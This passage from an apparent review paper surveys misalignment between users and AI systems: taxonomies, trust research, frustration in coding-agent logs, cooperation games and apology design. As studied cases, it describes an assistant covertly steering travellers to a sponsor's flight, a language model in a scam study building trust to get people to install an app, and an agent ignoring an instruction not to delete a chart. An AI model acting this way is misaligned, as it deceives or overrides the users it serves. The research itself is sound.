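None of the five gives an ignored instruction its own class. Tolmeijer and colleagues would call it a system failure, since the agent didn't do what its makers intended, but a misread request is often a system failure too. The sponsor's flight is also hard to classify under their scheme. The travel company meant its assistant to recommend that flight and may well think it should do so again, which makes the case an expectation failure. A traveller who thinks the assistant should have recommended the cheaper flight would call it a design failure. Whether a system "should" have acted as it did depends on who is judging, and the taxonomy, which the paper presents as a robot-centred tool for designers, has no separate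 place for a deployer whose interests differ from the user's.

Terry and colleagues' account has the same gap for a different reason. They consider a user working with an AI system towards the user's own goal, and deliberately leave out deceptive systems and those that exploit loopholes in their objectives. Their stages are more useful to a designer deciding what to put on the screen, though one feature may serve several stages. For example, they discuss a spreadsheet tool that writes code from a request and turns the code back into plain-language steps, which the user can edit. The steps show how the tool interpreted the request, let the user change its method and help them understand the result.

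Terry and colleagues also suggest that the gulfs may be impossible to close completely for very advanced systems. A general-purpose assistant can have countless uses, including some its developer never planned, so it may be unable to tell the user everything it can and can't do. If so, designers can reduce expectation mismatches but not eliminate them.

Shen and colleagues distinguish aligning AI to humans from aligning humans to AI, which helps when someone has to decide whether to change the product or inform its users. But "aligning AI to humans" covers the sponsor's flight, the misread request and the deleted chart, so most of the distinctions between these cases are lost.

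*LCAM* is the only one of the five with a separate layer for tone. Suppose someone asks for help with a eulogy for their father and gets an efficient list of headings. The assistant has no competing goal and has understood the task, and the user may have had no particular view of its abilities. One could stretch the interpretation gap to cover the missing sympathy, which the user didn't ask for, but the affective layer fits better. *LCAM* also points out that warmth may help in low-stakes coaching but, in a conversation about mental health, may suggest a capacity for care that the system doesn't have. The paper calls its framework conceptual and normative, and doesn't claim that the five layers are independent of each other or have been validated by experiments.

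Long and Chilton mainly add the effect of time. In one example, a user planning a trip says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent may save this remark and apply it to later trips, when a short journey to the airport matters more. At that point one could call it an interpretation gap, because the agent has treated a single decision as a standing rule. But if the user accepts the suggestion each time out of habit, the agent may take each acceptance as confirmation. Classifying one exchange at a time can easily miss this, since no single booking looks wrong.

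Unlike most of these schemes, the three classes have the advantage of separating conflicting goals from misread instructions and mistaken expectations. A clearer request can help an agent that misread the first one, but not an agent following a sponsor's instructions.

### What users call misalignment

Researchers devised all of these categories, and users might classify misalignment differently. *Co-Constructing Alignment* offers a small check on this. The participants were 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks before a workshop, they kept a diary of moments when a response "didn't quite fit the situation". They recorded what they had asked for and why, where the output went wrong, and how they immediately responded. They then met in four groups, for about three hours each, to discuss which of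 their values were at stake.

The participants mostly described unexpected responses and breakdowns, such as failures to meet a task's requirements or social expectations, rather than abstract ethical violations. They did name broader concerns, such as research integrity and sustainability, when they discussed the values at risk. The remedies they imagined included adjusting the model's behaviour, interpreting it, and deliberately not engaging with the model.

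This gives some support to treating expectations as part of alignment, since users often discover a problem by being surprised. The support is weak because people were asked on the diary form to note where the output diverged from their expectations, so almost any entry would describe an unmet expectation, whatever its cause.

The study can't show how common each kind of misalignment is, because nobody sorted the entries into the three kinds and the participants came from the researchers' academic networks. Two of the researchers grouped the material separately and then discussed their interpretations. To preserve different readings, they didn't measure how far they agreed. The diaries do suggest that tone and manners deserve more attention than they get in this three-part classification.

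### Reading a cause from a conversation

The three classes help with diagnosis only if someone can tell them apart. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 26.85% of episodes. The share was 49.50% for faulty code and 48.17% for inaccurate reports, which often depend on files or actions that don't appear in the conversation.

The difficulty extends to another 36.49% of episodes, which carried the label for a clear instruction that the agent didn't follow. That label describes the failure but not its cause. The two labels can't apply to the same episode, so together they cover 63.34% of the total, although a few of the ignored instructions may also have had a more specific cause.

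Judges also disagreed about the causes they did assign. The two experts agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed 60% of the time on the same episodes. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about each aspect of an episode separately rather than all at once, its labels for the cause matched its earlier ones only 61% of the time. They suggest this is because judging why something went wrong depends on first deciding what went wrong.

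Incomplete records can make an agent appear to have failed when it didn't. Of the suspected episodes that the researchers rejected, 35.68% involved something the agent seemed not to have done but might have done outside the visible log.

Controlled tests could reveal more than a log can. A tester who can rerun the same task many times could change one thing at a time:

- Ask the agent to restate the request before it starts. A wrong restatement points to an interpretation gap.
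- Repeat the instruction just before the agent acts. If it then complies more often, it was probably losing track of the instruction.
- Reverse the instruction, as with the code comments, to look for a tendency that outweighs it.
- Name a different sponsor in the system prompt. If the recommendation changes with it, the deployer's instruction is responsible.
- Ask users beforehand what they think the system will do. Their answers would show whether they had a false belief before anything went wrong.

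An agent could restate a request correctly without understanding all its implications, and the tests could point to several causes at once. Even so, the tests are probably more reliable than asking the agent to explain itself afterwards.

A traveller with one wrong booking can't run most of these tests and normally can't see the system prompt. The travel company can do both, but if the cause is its own deal with a sponsor, it has little reason to publish what it finds.

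## Effects on trust

A traveller whose AI assistant has booked the wrong flight must decide whether to use it again, usually without knowing what went wrong. They may conclude that the assistant is incompetent, that it serves someone else's interests, or that they never understood what it does. Research on trust, first in colleagues and later in machines, helps predict which conclusion each kind of misalignment will lead to.

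### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust between people at work, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. A traveller who lets an AI assistant choose and pay for a flight trusts it in this sense, and with much more than a traveller who checks every fare first.

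They identify three grounds for trusting someone:

- Ability is skill in a particular area. An assistant may be good at finding cheap flights and poor at judging how long it takes to get from the airport to a meeting.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit to itself.
- Integrity means keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable. Consistency alone isn't enough, because someone can be consistently selfish.

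The three can vary separately, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. In one of their examples, a potential mentor is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee, who may therefore hesitate to admit mistakes to the mentor. A meta-analysis of 132 studies, cited in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, supported this account of trust in organisations.

It is less obvious that a machine can be benevolent. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, match the three grounds for trust to things people can learn about an automated system. Ability corresponds to performance, which is what the system does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds to process, which is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, which is why its designers built it. For a booking assistant, purpose includes whom the travel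 company wants it to serve.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See argue that trust should match what a system can do, which they call good calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to rely on it when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust, in their terms, falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to reject useful help, as some paper mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers.

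Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so they don't always change together. A person may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it because they have no alternative.

Calibration also depends on how finely people adjust their trust. If someone trusts an assistant that is right half the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. If they trust an assistant equally to find flights and to interpret visa rules, even though it is much better at one than the other, their trust lacks functional specificity.

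By this standard, losing trust can be an improvement. A traveller who learns about the sponsor and stops letting the assistant choose flights has better calibrated trust than before.

### A prediction for each kind of misalignment

The definitions suggest which of these grounds each of the three kinds of misalignment should damage, but neither Mayer and colleagues nor Lee and See tested these inferences.

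| Misalignment | What it should damage | What the user might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | Perceived benevolence and integrity | It is working for someone else |
| Interpretation gap | Perceived ability | It doesn't understand what I ask |
| Expectation mismatch | Predictability | I can't tell what it will do |

The prediction about expectation mismatches has the weakest basis, because predictability isn't one of the three grounds for trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but this makes employees less willing to bring any. Lee and See treat predictability as part of performance, which would make this a second prediction about ability. Other models of trust count predictability separately. A surprise can also be pleasant, as it was for the participant who expected to supply the material for some slides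 and found that the agent did the research itself.

A goal conflict should make an AI system seem less benevolent only if the user blames the system's aims. *Responsible (use of) AI* notes that it is unclear whether people attribute an AI system's behaviour to good intentions or just to its programming. A traveller who discovers the sponsorship may stop trusting the travel company without thinking any worse of the model.

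Users can also mistake a lack of competence for a lack of integrity. An agent that deletes a chart after being told to leave it alone may just be unreliable, but the user could reasonably think it disregarded their wishes. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* warns that a failure of competence in one area can worsen people's view of a system's integrity in another.

### Robots that cross a line or refuse to help

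According to earlier research cited in *Denial and Empathy*, breaches of integrity tend to damage trust between people more than failures of competence do. If people judge machines the same way, goal conflicts should damage trust more than other kinds of misalignment.

*Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) describes an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that tested how a robot's handling of a conflict affects trust. The researchers seated 20 people, one at a time, about a metre behind a line of red tape and told them it marked a comfort zone that no robot should enter. While each person worked on a dot-to-dot puzzle, the humanoid robot Pepper approached to "scan" their progress, which required it to come within about half a metre. The experimenter, who was present throughout, controlled the robot's actions.

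Each participant experienced four versions, in varying orders. The robot asked, "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" in two of them and crossed without asking in the other two. It explained its reason in one version of each kind. After each encounter, participants rated the robot on six items, including their comfort, its predictability and whether it might harm them, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score.

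Participants trusted the robot more when it asked first (F(1, 19) = 23.84, p < 0.001). This F value implies a large effect, about 1.1 standard deviations of the differences between each person's scores. It also implies a partial eta squared (a measure of how much variation an effect explains) of about 0.56, but the paper reports 0.239. The explanations made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.491), whether or not the robot had asked.

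Goals clashed in all four versions, so the clash alone can't explain the difference in trust. The robot lowered trust by settling the conflict in its own favour. This fits the first prediction, and the interviews give it some support. One participant was offended that the robot had crossed anyway and hesitated to show it the puzzle, and another said the robot seemed to be testing limits.

But the researchers had also told people that no robot should cross the line, so crossing it also violated their expectations. Several participants described surprise or confusion rather than ill will, and one said she never felt the robot would harm her. The trust score combined comfort, predictability and other judgements, so it can't be used to separate the two explanations. It also measured only stated trust, since participants didn't have to decide whether to rely on the robot afterwards.

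The study may have found no benefit from explanations because of their timing. When the robot crossed without asking, it gave its reason only after it had crossed, and one participant said that an explanation had to come before the crossing or not at all. The study also had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Explanations did help in a study where trust had time to recover. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined requests for immediate help. Trust first fell by a similar amount with or without an explanation, but recovered better when the robot had given one. The researchers suggest that people may doubt a robot's integrity when it won't change its priorities on request. That also fits the first prediction, but the study didn't compare the refusal with a failure of competence.

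A cleaner test would have a robot cause the same loss once by accident and once on purpose. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast for human and robot partners but focuses on how trust recovers.

### Competence and warmth

Studies that vary a system's qualities, rather than how it fails, suggest that competence affects trust most. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people trusted a language model 2.31 points more at the highest level of competence than at the lowest (d = 0.72, a fairly large effect). The same change in warmth raised trust by only 0.60 points. People also trusted the model somewhat more when it expressed an understanding of their perspective, but expressing shared feelings had no effect.

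Research on robots gives a similar order. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports meta-analytic correlations with trust of 0.60 for reliability and 0.45 for warmth. It reports the same correlation and confidence interval for transparency and communication, so the 0.45 may be an average for a group of factors rather than a separate estimate for warmth.

Not every study fits this order. *Cognitive Trust in HRI: Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong* (2025) varied how well a robot found cubes and whether it followed the participant or waited in place.

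These results don't refute the prediction that goal conflicts especially damage trust, because warmth is a poor measure of benevolence. A charming assistant can still steer the user to a sponsor's flight when a cheaper one is available. Someone who cares little about an assistant's warmth might still stop using it if they learned it had been working against them. For language models, the prediction remains plausible but largely untested.

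### Harm that nobody notices, and trivial errors that everyone does

People can lose trust only over failures they notice. Suppose an assistant books 100 flights for a company and chooses one that is €45 too expensive 20 times, but the staff notice only 5 of these mistakes. They will think it chooses well 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Another assistant always chooses the right flight but misspells the destination in 8 of 100 confirmation emails, and the staff notice every error. It appears to get only 92% of bookings right, although its mistakes cost nothing and the first assistant's cost €900.

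Goal conflicts are particularly likely to go unnoticed, as they did for most readers whom an assistant steered towards sponsored e-books.

Trust in an AI system can grow while the system works against someone, if its exploitative aim is hidden. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, 22 people chatted for a week with a human partner and a language model posing as one. Both partners tried to build trust and then asked the participant to install an app. Participants trusted the model more than the human (p = 0.007). After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. During the chats, participants thought both partners were people, so the study doesn't show how much they would trust a system they knew was an AI.

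Good performance can make the remaining errors harder to catch. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that users may be more likely to overtrust a language model that is usually right than one that is obviously unreliable. Suppose one assistant is wrong 20% of the time, and its user checks 90% of its answers and catches every error in those. Two errors per 100 answers will go unnoticed. If a better assistant is wrong 5% of the time but its user checks only 20% of its answers, four will go unnoticed.

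Visible errors on simple tasks may have the opposite effect. People sometimes abandon simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion. In other studies, people preferred algorithms to human judgement. Some earlier experiments found that people rated a system as less accurate when it made errors on easy tasks rather than hard ones.

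In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects reliance. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. It was in their interest to bid honestly, because a higher bid raised their chance of getting the tool but not the price they paid.

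People who had seen errors on easy tasks bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for errors on hard tasks, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.161). But their questionnaire answers showed a larger fall in how useful they expected AI to be (p = 0.036). So errors on easy tasks may affect what people say about a system more than whether they use it. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found signs that these errors put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

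This is a good reason to measure both attitude and use, as *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends. Researchers might have concluded from a questionnaire alone that easy errors reduced use, and they would have missed the change in attitude if they had looked only at the bids.

### Trust over repeated errors

The bids also show how people respond as errors accumulate. Someone who expects the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration should pay at most its success rate multiplied by $0.50.

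| Errors in ten attempts | Break-even price | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The low bids don't prove undertrust. Participants had to write their own requests and may have doubted their skill, and some people dislike gambling. The change between groups is more revealing, because the break-even price fell by 20 cents between one error and five, while the average bid fell by only 6. Some caution is sensible after only ten attempts, but the small drop in bids looks like the poor resolution that Lee and See describe, in which a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

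Continued errors don't always reduce trust further. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) asked people three times to rate a robot that helps with bathing. Their ratings of its reliability and competence fell when it first made mistakes, then returned almost to their original level even though the mistakes continued. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but suggested that people may have seen these errors as less serious than those of a feeding robot in the same study. People may also have got used to a robot that made mistakes without hurting anyone. In that case, their recovered trust could be about right for the robot's safety but too high for its competence.

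Success can restore trust without an apology. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each one they bet money on the robot or a coin toss. Failures reduced their confidence in the robot, some kinds more than others, and later successes restored it. A success had the same effect straight after a failure as it did with no failure before it. But these were all failures of ability, and a bet measures only whether someone expects the robot to succeed. Three good bookings may not reassure a traveller who has discovered that an assistant secretly favours a sponsor, since it will still choose the right flight whenever the sponsor's is the cheapest.

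Reacting to the latest result can also be a mistake. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who saw the outcomes of their decisions generally came to trust an accurate system more. But after following advice that left them worse off than their own judgment would have, they trusted the system less on the next task and performed worse. This analysis was exploratory, and the drop in trust may not have caused the worse performance. Still, one bad result is little reason to ignore a system that is better than its user on average, because even such a system will sometimes give the worse answer.

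### Whether distrust spreads

Distrust can spread from one task to another. Vafa and colleagues found that one wrong answer can change what people expect on a different question. This is reasonable if the tasks need the same skill, but it becomes undertrust if, for example, someone stops using an assistant for translation because it can't count the letters in a word.

When a person working with an AI system fails, blame doesn't necessarily spread to the system. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician who worked with AI support and either succeeded or failed. Failure lowered their trust in the technician on all three measures but had no detectable effect on their stated trust in the AI or in the team. The researchers didn't test whether the effects on trust in the technician and trust in the AI differed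 significantly, so the study doesn't show that people blamed the technician more.

Distrust may also spread from one AI system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that people think worse of AI systems in general after one of them acts immorally. The researchers suggest that people may see AI systems as a homogeneous group. The study concerns moral judgement rather than reliance, so people might think worse of all AI systems but still use them.

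How far distrust should spread depends on the cause of the misalignment. If a travel company's instructions make its assistant favour a sponsor, a customer has reason to be wary of the company's other assistants, but not of a hospital's assistant that runs on the same model. If the model itself often misreads dates, the hospital's patients should be wary too. If the customer just wrongly assumed the assistant could buy tickets, there is little reason to distrust other systems, though the customer should check what each one can do before relying on it. Users who can't tell these causes apart may well distrust the wrong systems.

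## Effects on frustration and cooperation

A person can trust an AI system and still find it frustrating to use. Frustration is the response to a blocked goal, as when someone tries to book a flight and the assistant keeps asking for the same passport number. Disappointment follows a result worse than the person expected, even if nothing blocked their goal. Distrust concerns what the person expects the system to do next.

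Frustration, disappointment and distrust often occur together, but not always. A traveller who follows an assistant's advice to a dull hotel may feel disappointed even though the booking went smoothly. One who learns months later that the hotel paid for the recommendation may distrust the assistant without ever feeling frustrated. An extra identity check may frustrate a bank's customer while giving them more reason to trust the bank's assistant.

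Any of the three kinds of misalignment can cause frustration, because each can block what the user is trying to do.

### Signs of frustration in surveys and logs

Researchers can measure frustration by asking people how they feel or by looking for signs in their behavior. The NASA Task Load Index, a common workload questionnaire, includes a question about frustration. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an experiment that used the index after each round of a cooperative game, alongside separate questions about trust, coordination and satisfaction. Separate questions let researchers identify a partner that people trust but find exhausting. But a single rating for a whole session can't show which moment caused the frustration.

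Logs can show when users interrupt or correct an AI system, but they don't record how users felt. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their exchanges with coding agents and links them to the code they eventually saved. In sessions with Claude Code, which made up about 69% of the data, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

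Developers pushed back in half of all turns, but they were not necessarily frustrated each time. The "correction" label includes developers who changed their minds, with messages such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Pushback was most common, at 74%, in two kinds of work. One was building user interfaces, where developers may simply need several rounds of correction to settle on a design. Most sessions went reasonably well despite the pushback. A language model rated their success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50.

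An interruption can be a sign of good teamwork. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished its plan, a step that made up only 0.1% of its actions overall. In these cases, the developer stopped the agent before it changed any code, when a correction takes the least effort.

The pushback figure is also approximate. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the messages, and in 79 of 100 test cases it agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback. It was instructed to lean towards pushback when it was unsure and the message contained words such as "undo" or "wrong".

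*SWE-Together* (2026) turned sessions from SWE-chat into repeatable tests with a simulated user, and human judges couldn't reliably tell the resulting conversations from real ones. A program with nothing at stake can therefore produce much the same complaints as a developer who has lost patience, which is another reason for caution when inferring frustration from what users write. More capable agents needed far fewer corrections, so the number of corrections was still a useful measure of how much steering an agent required, though not of how users felt about providing it.

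Logs can miss frustration too. If a developer gives up and saves none of the agent's work, the session never enters the dataset, so the most frustrated users may be missing from it. The average success rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that the true average would be 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had ended this way and deserved a rating of zero.

The share of an agent's code that survives is an even weaker indicator of developers' feelings. Developers kept 59.4% of what agents wrote, and most of the rest was code they chose not to save. A developer may be happy to discard a prototype, or may keep a function that took many frustrating attempts. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the share was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and a larger share of sessions came from agents other than Claude Code,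 so the two figures cover different mixes of people and tools.

### From unmet expectations to disuse

Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, reviewed 24 articles on AI in fields where failures can kill or injure people, most of them on healthcare. They conclude that unmet expectations easily lead to distrust, frustration and disuse (not using an available system, or giving it up), especially among people who already have a low opinion of AI.

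The conclusion about frustration and disuse rests on a single study of a small humanoid robot that helped people with Parkinson's disease sort their medication. The robot's procedure differed from the patients' own, which also varied from person to person. This mismatch confused the patients and made them doubt that they would want to use the robot every day. Such doubts are weaker evidence of disuse than patients actually abandoning the robot.

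The evidence on distrust comes from another of the 24 articles, about a tool that helps doctors examine prostate tissue. Some practitioners expected the tool to predict outcomes accurately, while others expected it only to point out suspicious regions. Inaccurate output bothered the second group less.

A hospital may also abandon a tool for reasons that have little to do with misalignment. Bach and colleagues found that medical users considered regulatory approval, legal liability and price as well as the tool's performance.

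Disuse can be a mistake, as it was for the pessimist who wouldn't delegate to an assistant that had improved. It can also be sensible, even when the system saves time. Many people would rather do the work themselves than use an assistant that saves them ten minutes a day but leaves them irritable all afternoon.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People and AI systems cooperate when each adjusts its actions to the other's to achieve a joint result. Cooperation ends when people stop using the system, but it can also break down while they are still using it. This can happen when a system pushes its own goal until people resist, as some said they would when a cleaning robot gave them orders.

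People may also give a machine less than they would give a person in the same position. Economists study this kind of choice with simple games. Suppose the first player can either take £3 for each player or trust the second with a larger sum. The second player then either shares it, so that both get £6, or keeps £10 and leaves the first with nothing. The first player gains by trusting if the second shares, but sharing leaves the second player with £4 less than keeping the money.

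Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with cooperative AI agents than with cooperative humans. Participants withheld cooperation only when doing so served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents. The pattern appeared across nine experiments with four classic games and a new one called Reciprocity, according to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder.

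Distrust can't explain this, because people expected the machine to cooperate. They simply felt freer to take advantage of it.

The effect may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated both alike. The paper also cites studies in which adding a bot to a group improved cooperation between its human members, and others in which machines encouraged cooperation from people who didn't know whether their partner was human.

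These games only suggest what might happen between a system and its user. The AI agent in the games acts for nobody, so exploiting it harms no one in particular, whereas a real system often acts for a person. Karpus and colleagues warn that human drivers could exploit self-driving cars. If other drivers cut in front of a cooperative car 20 times on one trip and each delays it by 6 seconds, the passenger arrives 2 minutes late. A car that became more assertive in response would serve its passenger better but might provoke the same resistance as the cleaning robot did.

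### Systems that expect the wrong partner

An AI agent can also cooperate badly because its partner behaves differently from the one it learned to work with. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it, and both receive the same reward for every dish. A common way to train agents for games is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The agent becomes very efficient but learns to expect a partner who moves as it does.

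This expectation does little harm in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistake benefits the agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent expects 8 because it assumes its partner will choose the best move, but it gets 1.

Suppose the agent in the cooperative game also had a safe option worth 4, whatever its partner did. If p is the chance that the partner makes the best move, the ambitious option is worth this on average:

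8p + 1 × (1 − p)

That is more than 4 only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. An agent trained with itself acts as if p were 1. With a person who makes the best move 30% of the time, it will average 3.1 and would do better by playing safe.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game, built a model that imitated them, and trained a new agent to work with that model. They then had 60 people play in five kitchens, each with one of three agents. In three of the kitchens, the new agent scored higher than the other two, which had practised only with other agents. In the remaining kitchens, it did about as well as the better of those two.

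The researchers describe the agents that had never trained with a human model as headstrong. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents tended to keep walking in one direction, repeatedly colliding with the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, an agent waited for soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

Players learned to work around such habits, for example by keeping out of a corner that the agent always passed through. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why training on human play helped less with real people than with a simulated player, which couldn't adapt. A team's score can therefore hide a failure of cooperation, because two teams might serve the same number of soups even if the person does all the adjusting in one of them.

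This is direct evidence of misalignment, but the three classes don't describe it well. The interpretation gap comes closest, if it is stretched to include misreading what someone is doing as well as what they said. It isn't an expectation mismatch, because the system was wrong about the user rather than the user about the system.

A system can misjudge what its partner wants in the same way. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a player gathers tomatoes to make tomato soup, and the agent adds onions to the pot. The mixture matches no order and earns nothing. The agent had practised with varied partners, but they differed in how they made the highest-scoring soup rather than in which soup they liked. Training with varied partners helps only if they differ in the ways real people do.

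Agents have become better partners since then. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent called CoMeDi scored higher with human players in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did, though the study had only 25 participants. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared CoMeDi and four other agents with a new one, CECP. CECP had trained in many computer-generated kitchens with partners of varying skill while learning to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

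Seventy-three people played with all six agents in random order. The two test kitchens were new to CECP, and four of the other agents had trained specifically in them, but CECP still earned the highest scores. Players also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

These ratings link poor coordination to frustration more directly than any count of pushback. But players may have found CECP less frustrating only because they earned more points with it, so the ratings don't show which part of the experience mattered. Comparing two agents that score equally, one of which keeps blocking the player's path, would help settle this.

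### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

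Much depended on which of them that was. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review found both patterns with the same AI accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

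In most of the experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the people who are good at a task are also the ones who can tell when to overrule the AI. The figures for hotel reviews fit this explanation. People would also have scored 69% if they had followed the AI at random 78% of the time and their own judgement otherwise. With the birds, people must have had some sense of when the AI was right, because no such random mixture could have reached the 90% they scored.

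Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the earlier review had found no significant effect. The researchers describe these patterns as exploratory. They also used AI agents to find, select and code the papers, and checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

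Neither analysis measured misalignment, so they give only a hint of the harm it does. Someone who overrules good advice may well have a mistaken expectation of the AI, but people can also lose accuracy because they are tired or the task is badly designed. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, that isn't always a reason to remove the person. For example, the law may require a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

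Coding agents may cost less and introduce fewer security flaws when developers write some of the code themselves. In the SWE-chat data, sessions in which both the developer and the agent wrote code had a median cost of $0.92 per 100 saved lines, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote practically everything. An automated scan also found about a third as many new security flaws per line in the shared sessions. Baumann and colleagues adjusted their cost comparison for the type of request and project, but developers chose how to work, so those who wrote some of the code may simply have been more skilled.

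How well an agent works alone is also a poor guide to how well it works with someone. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested coding agents with a simulated user who started with incomplete instructions, revealed more as the work progressed and criticised the results. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. The coding tasks stayed the same and only the way the agents learned what the user wanted changed, so the drop is directly connected to misalignment.

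## Apologies and other ways to repair a misalignment

When the Lisbon assistant books the wrong flight, the traveller needs a ticket that works and some reason to think the next booking will go better. The kind of reason needed depends on why the assistant booked the wrong flight.

| What went wrong | What a repair has to do | A repair that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict: the assistant chose a sponsor's flight | Stop favouring the sponsor, or at least disclose the sponsorship | "Sorry, I misunderstood what you wanted" |
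| Interpretation gap: the flight lands after the meeting starts | Find out what the traveller meant and rebook | A notice about sponsorship |
| Expectation mismatch: the traveller thinks a fare search was a purchase | Say that the assistant can't buy tickets | A promise to search more carefully |
| Execution failure: the assistant ignored an instruction to avoid one airport | Rebook, and add a check that blocks that airport | A request for clearer instructions |

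An apology for a misunderstanding doesn't remove a sponsor's influence, and it gives the traveller a false explanation. They may word the next request more carefully and still get another sponsored flight.

Different failures to understand can call for different repairs. According to earlier work discussed in Harland and colleagues' review of research on AI apologies, a system that misinterprets a request should apologise, while one that can't interpret it at all mainly has to tell the user so and help them get past the problem. For conflicting goals, Tewari and Lindgren propose a dialogue in which the system tries to persuade the user. That might suit a robot carrying urgent medicine, but an assistant that persuades a traveller to accept a sponsor's flight is continuing the misalignment.

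### The parts of an apology

Harland and colleagues describe an apology as having five elements: the offender (here the AI system), the recipient (the user), the offence, the interaction in which the offender apologises, and the outcome. An offence can be any misaligned behaviour, intended or not, that harms or inconveniences the user.

An apology can have three types of outcome. An affective outcome changes how the recipient feels, for example by calming them. A regulatory outcome shows that the offender accepts the standard it broke and means to keep to it. An informative outcome helps the recipient understand what happened and what to expect. If a user is wrong about what a system can do, the informative outcome matters most, because the system may have no behaviour to reform.

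The review lists twelve components of an apology. The offender can state nine of them outright and usually shows the other three through its conduct. The table illustrates them with an apology from the Lisbon assistant for booking the €60 flight that lands two hours after the meeting starts.

| Component | In the assistant's apology |
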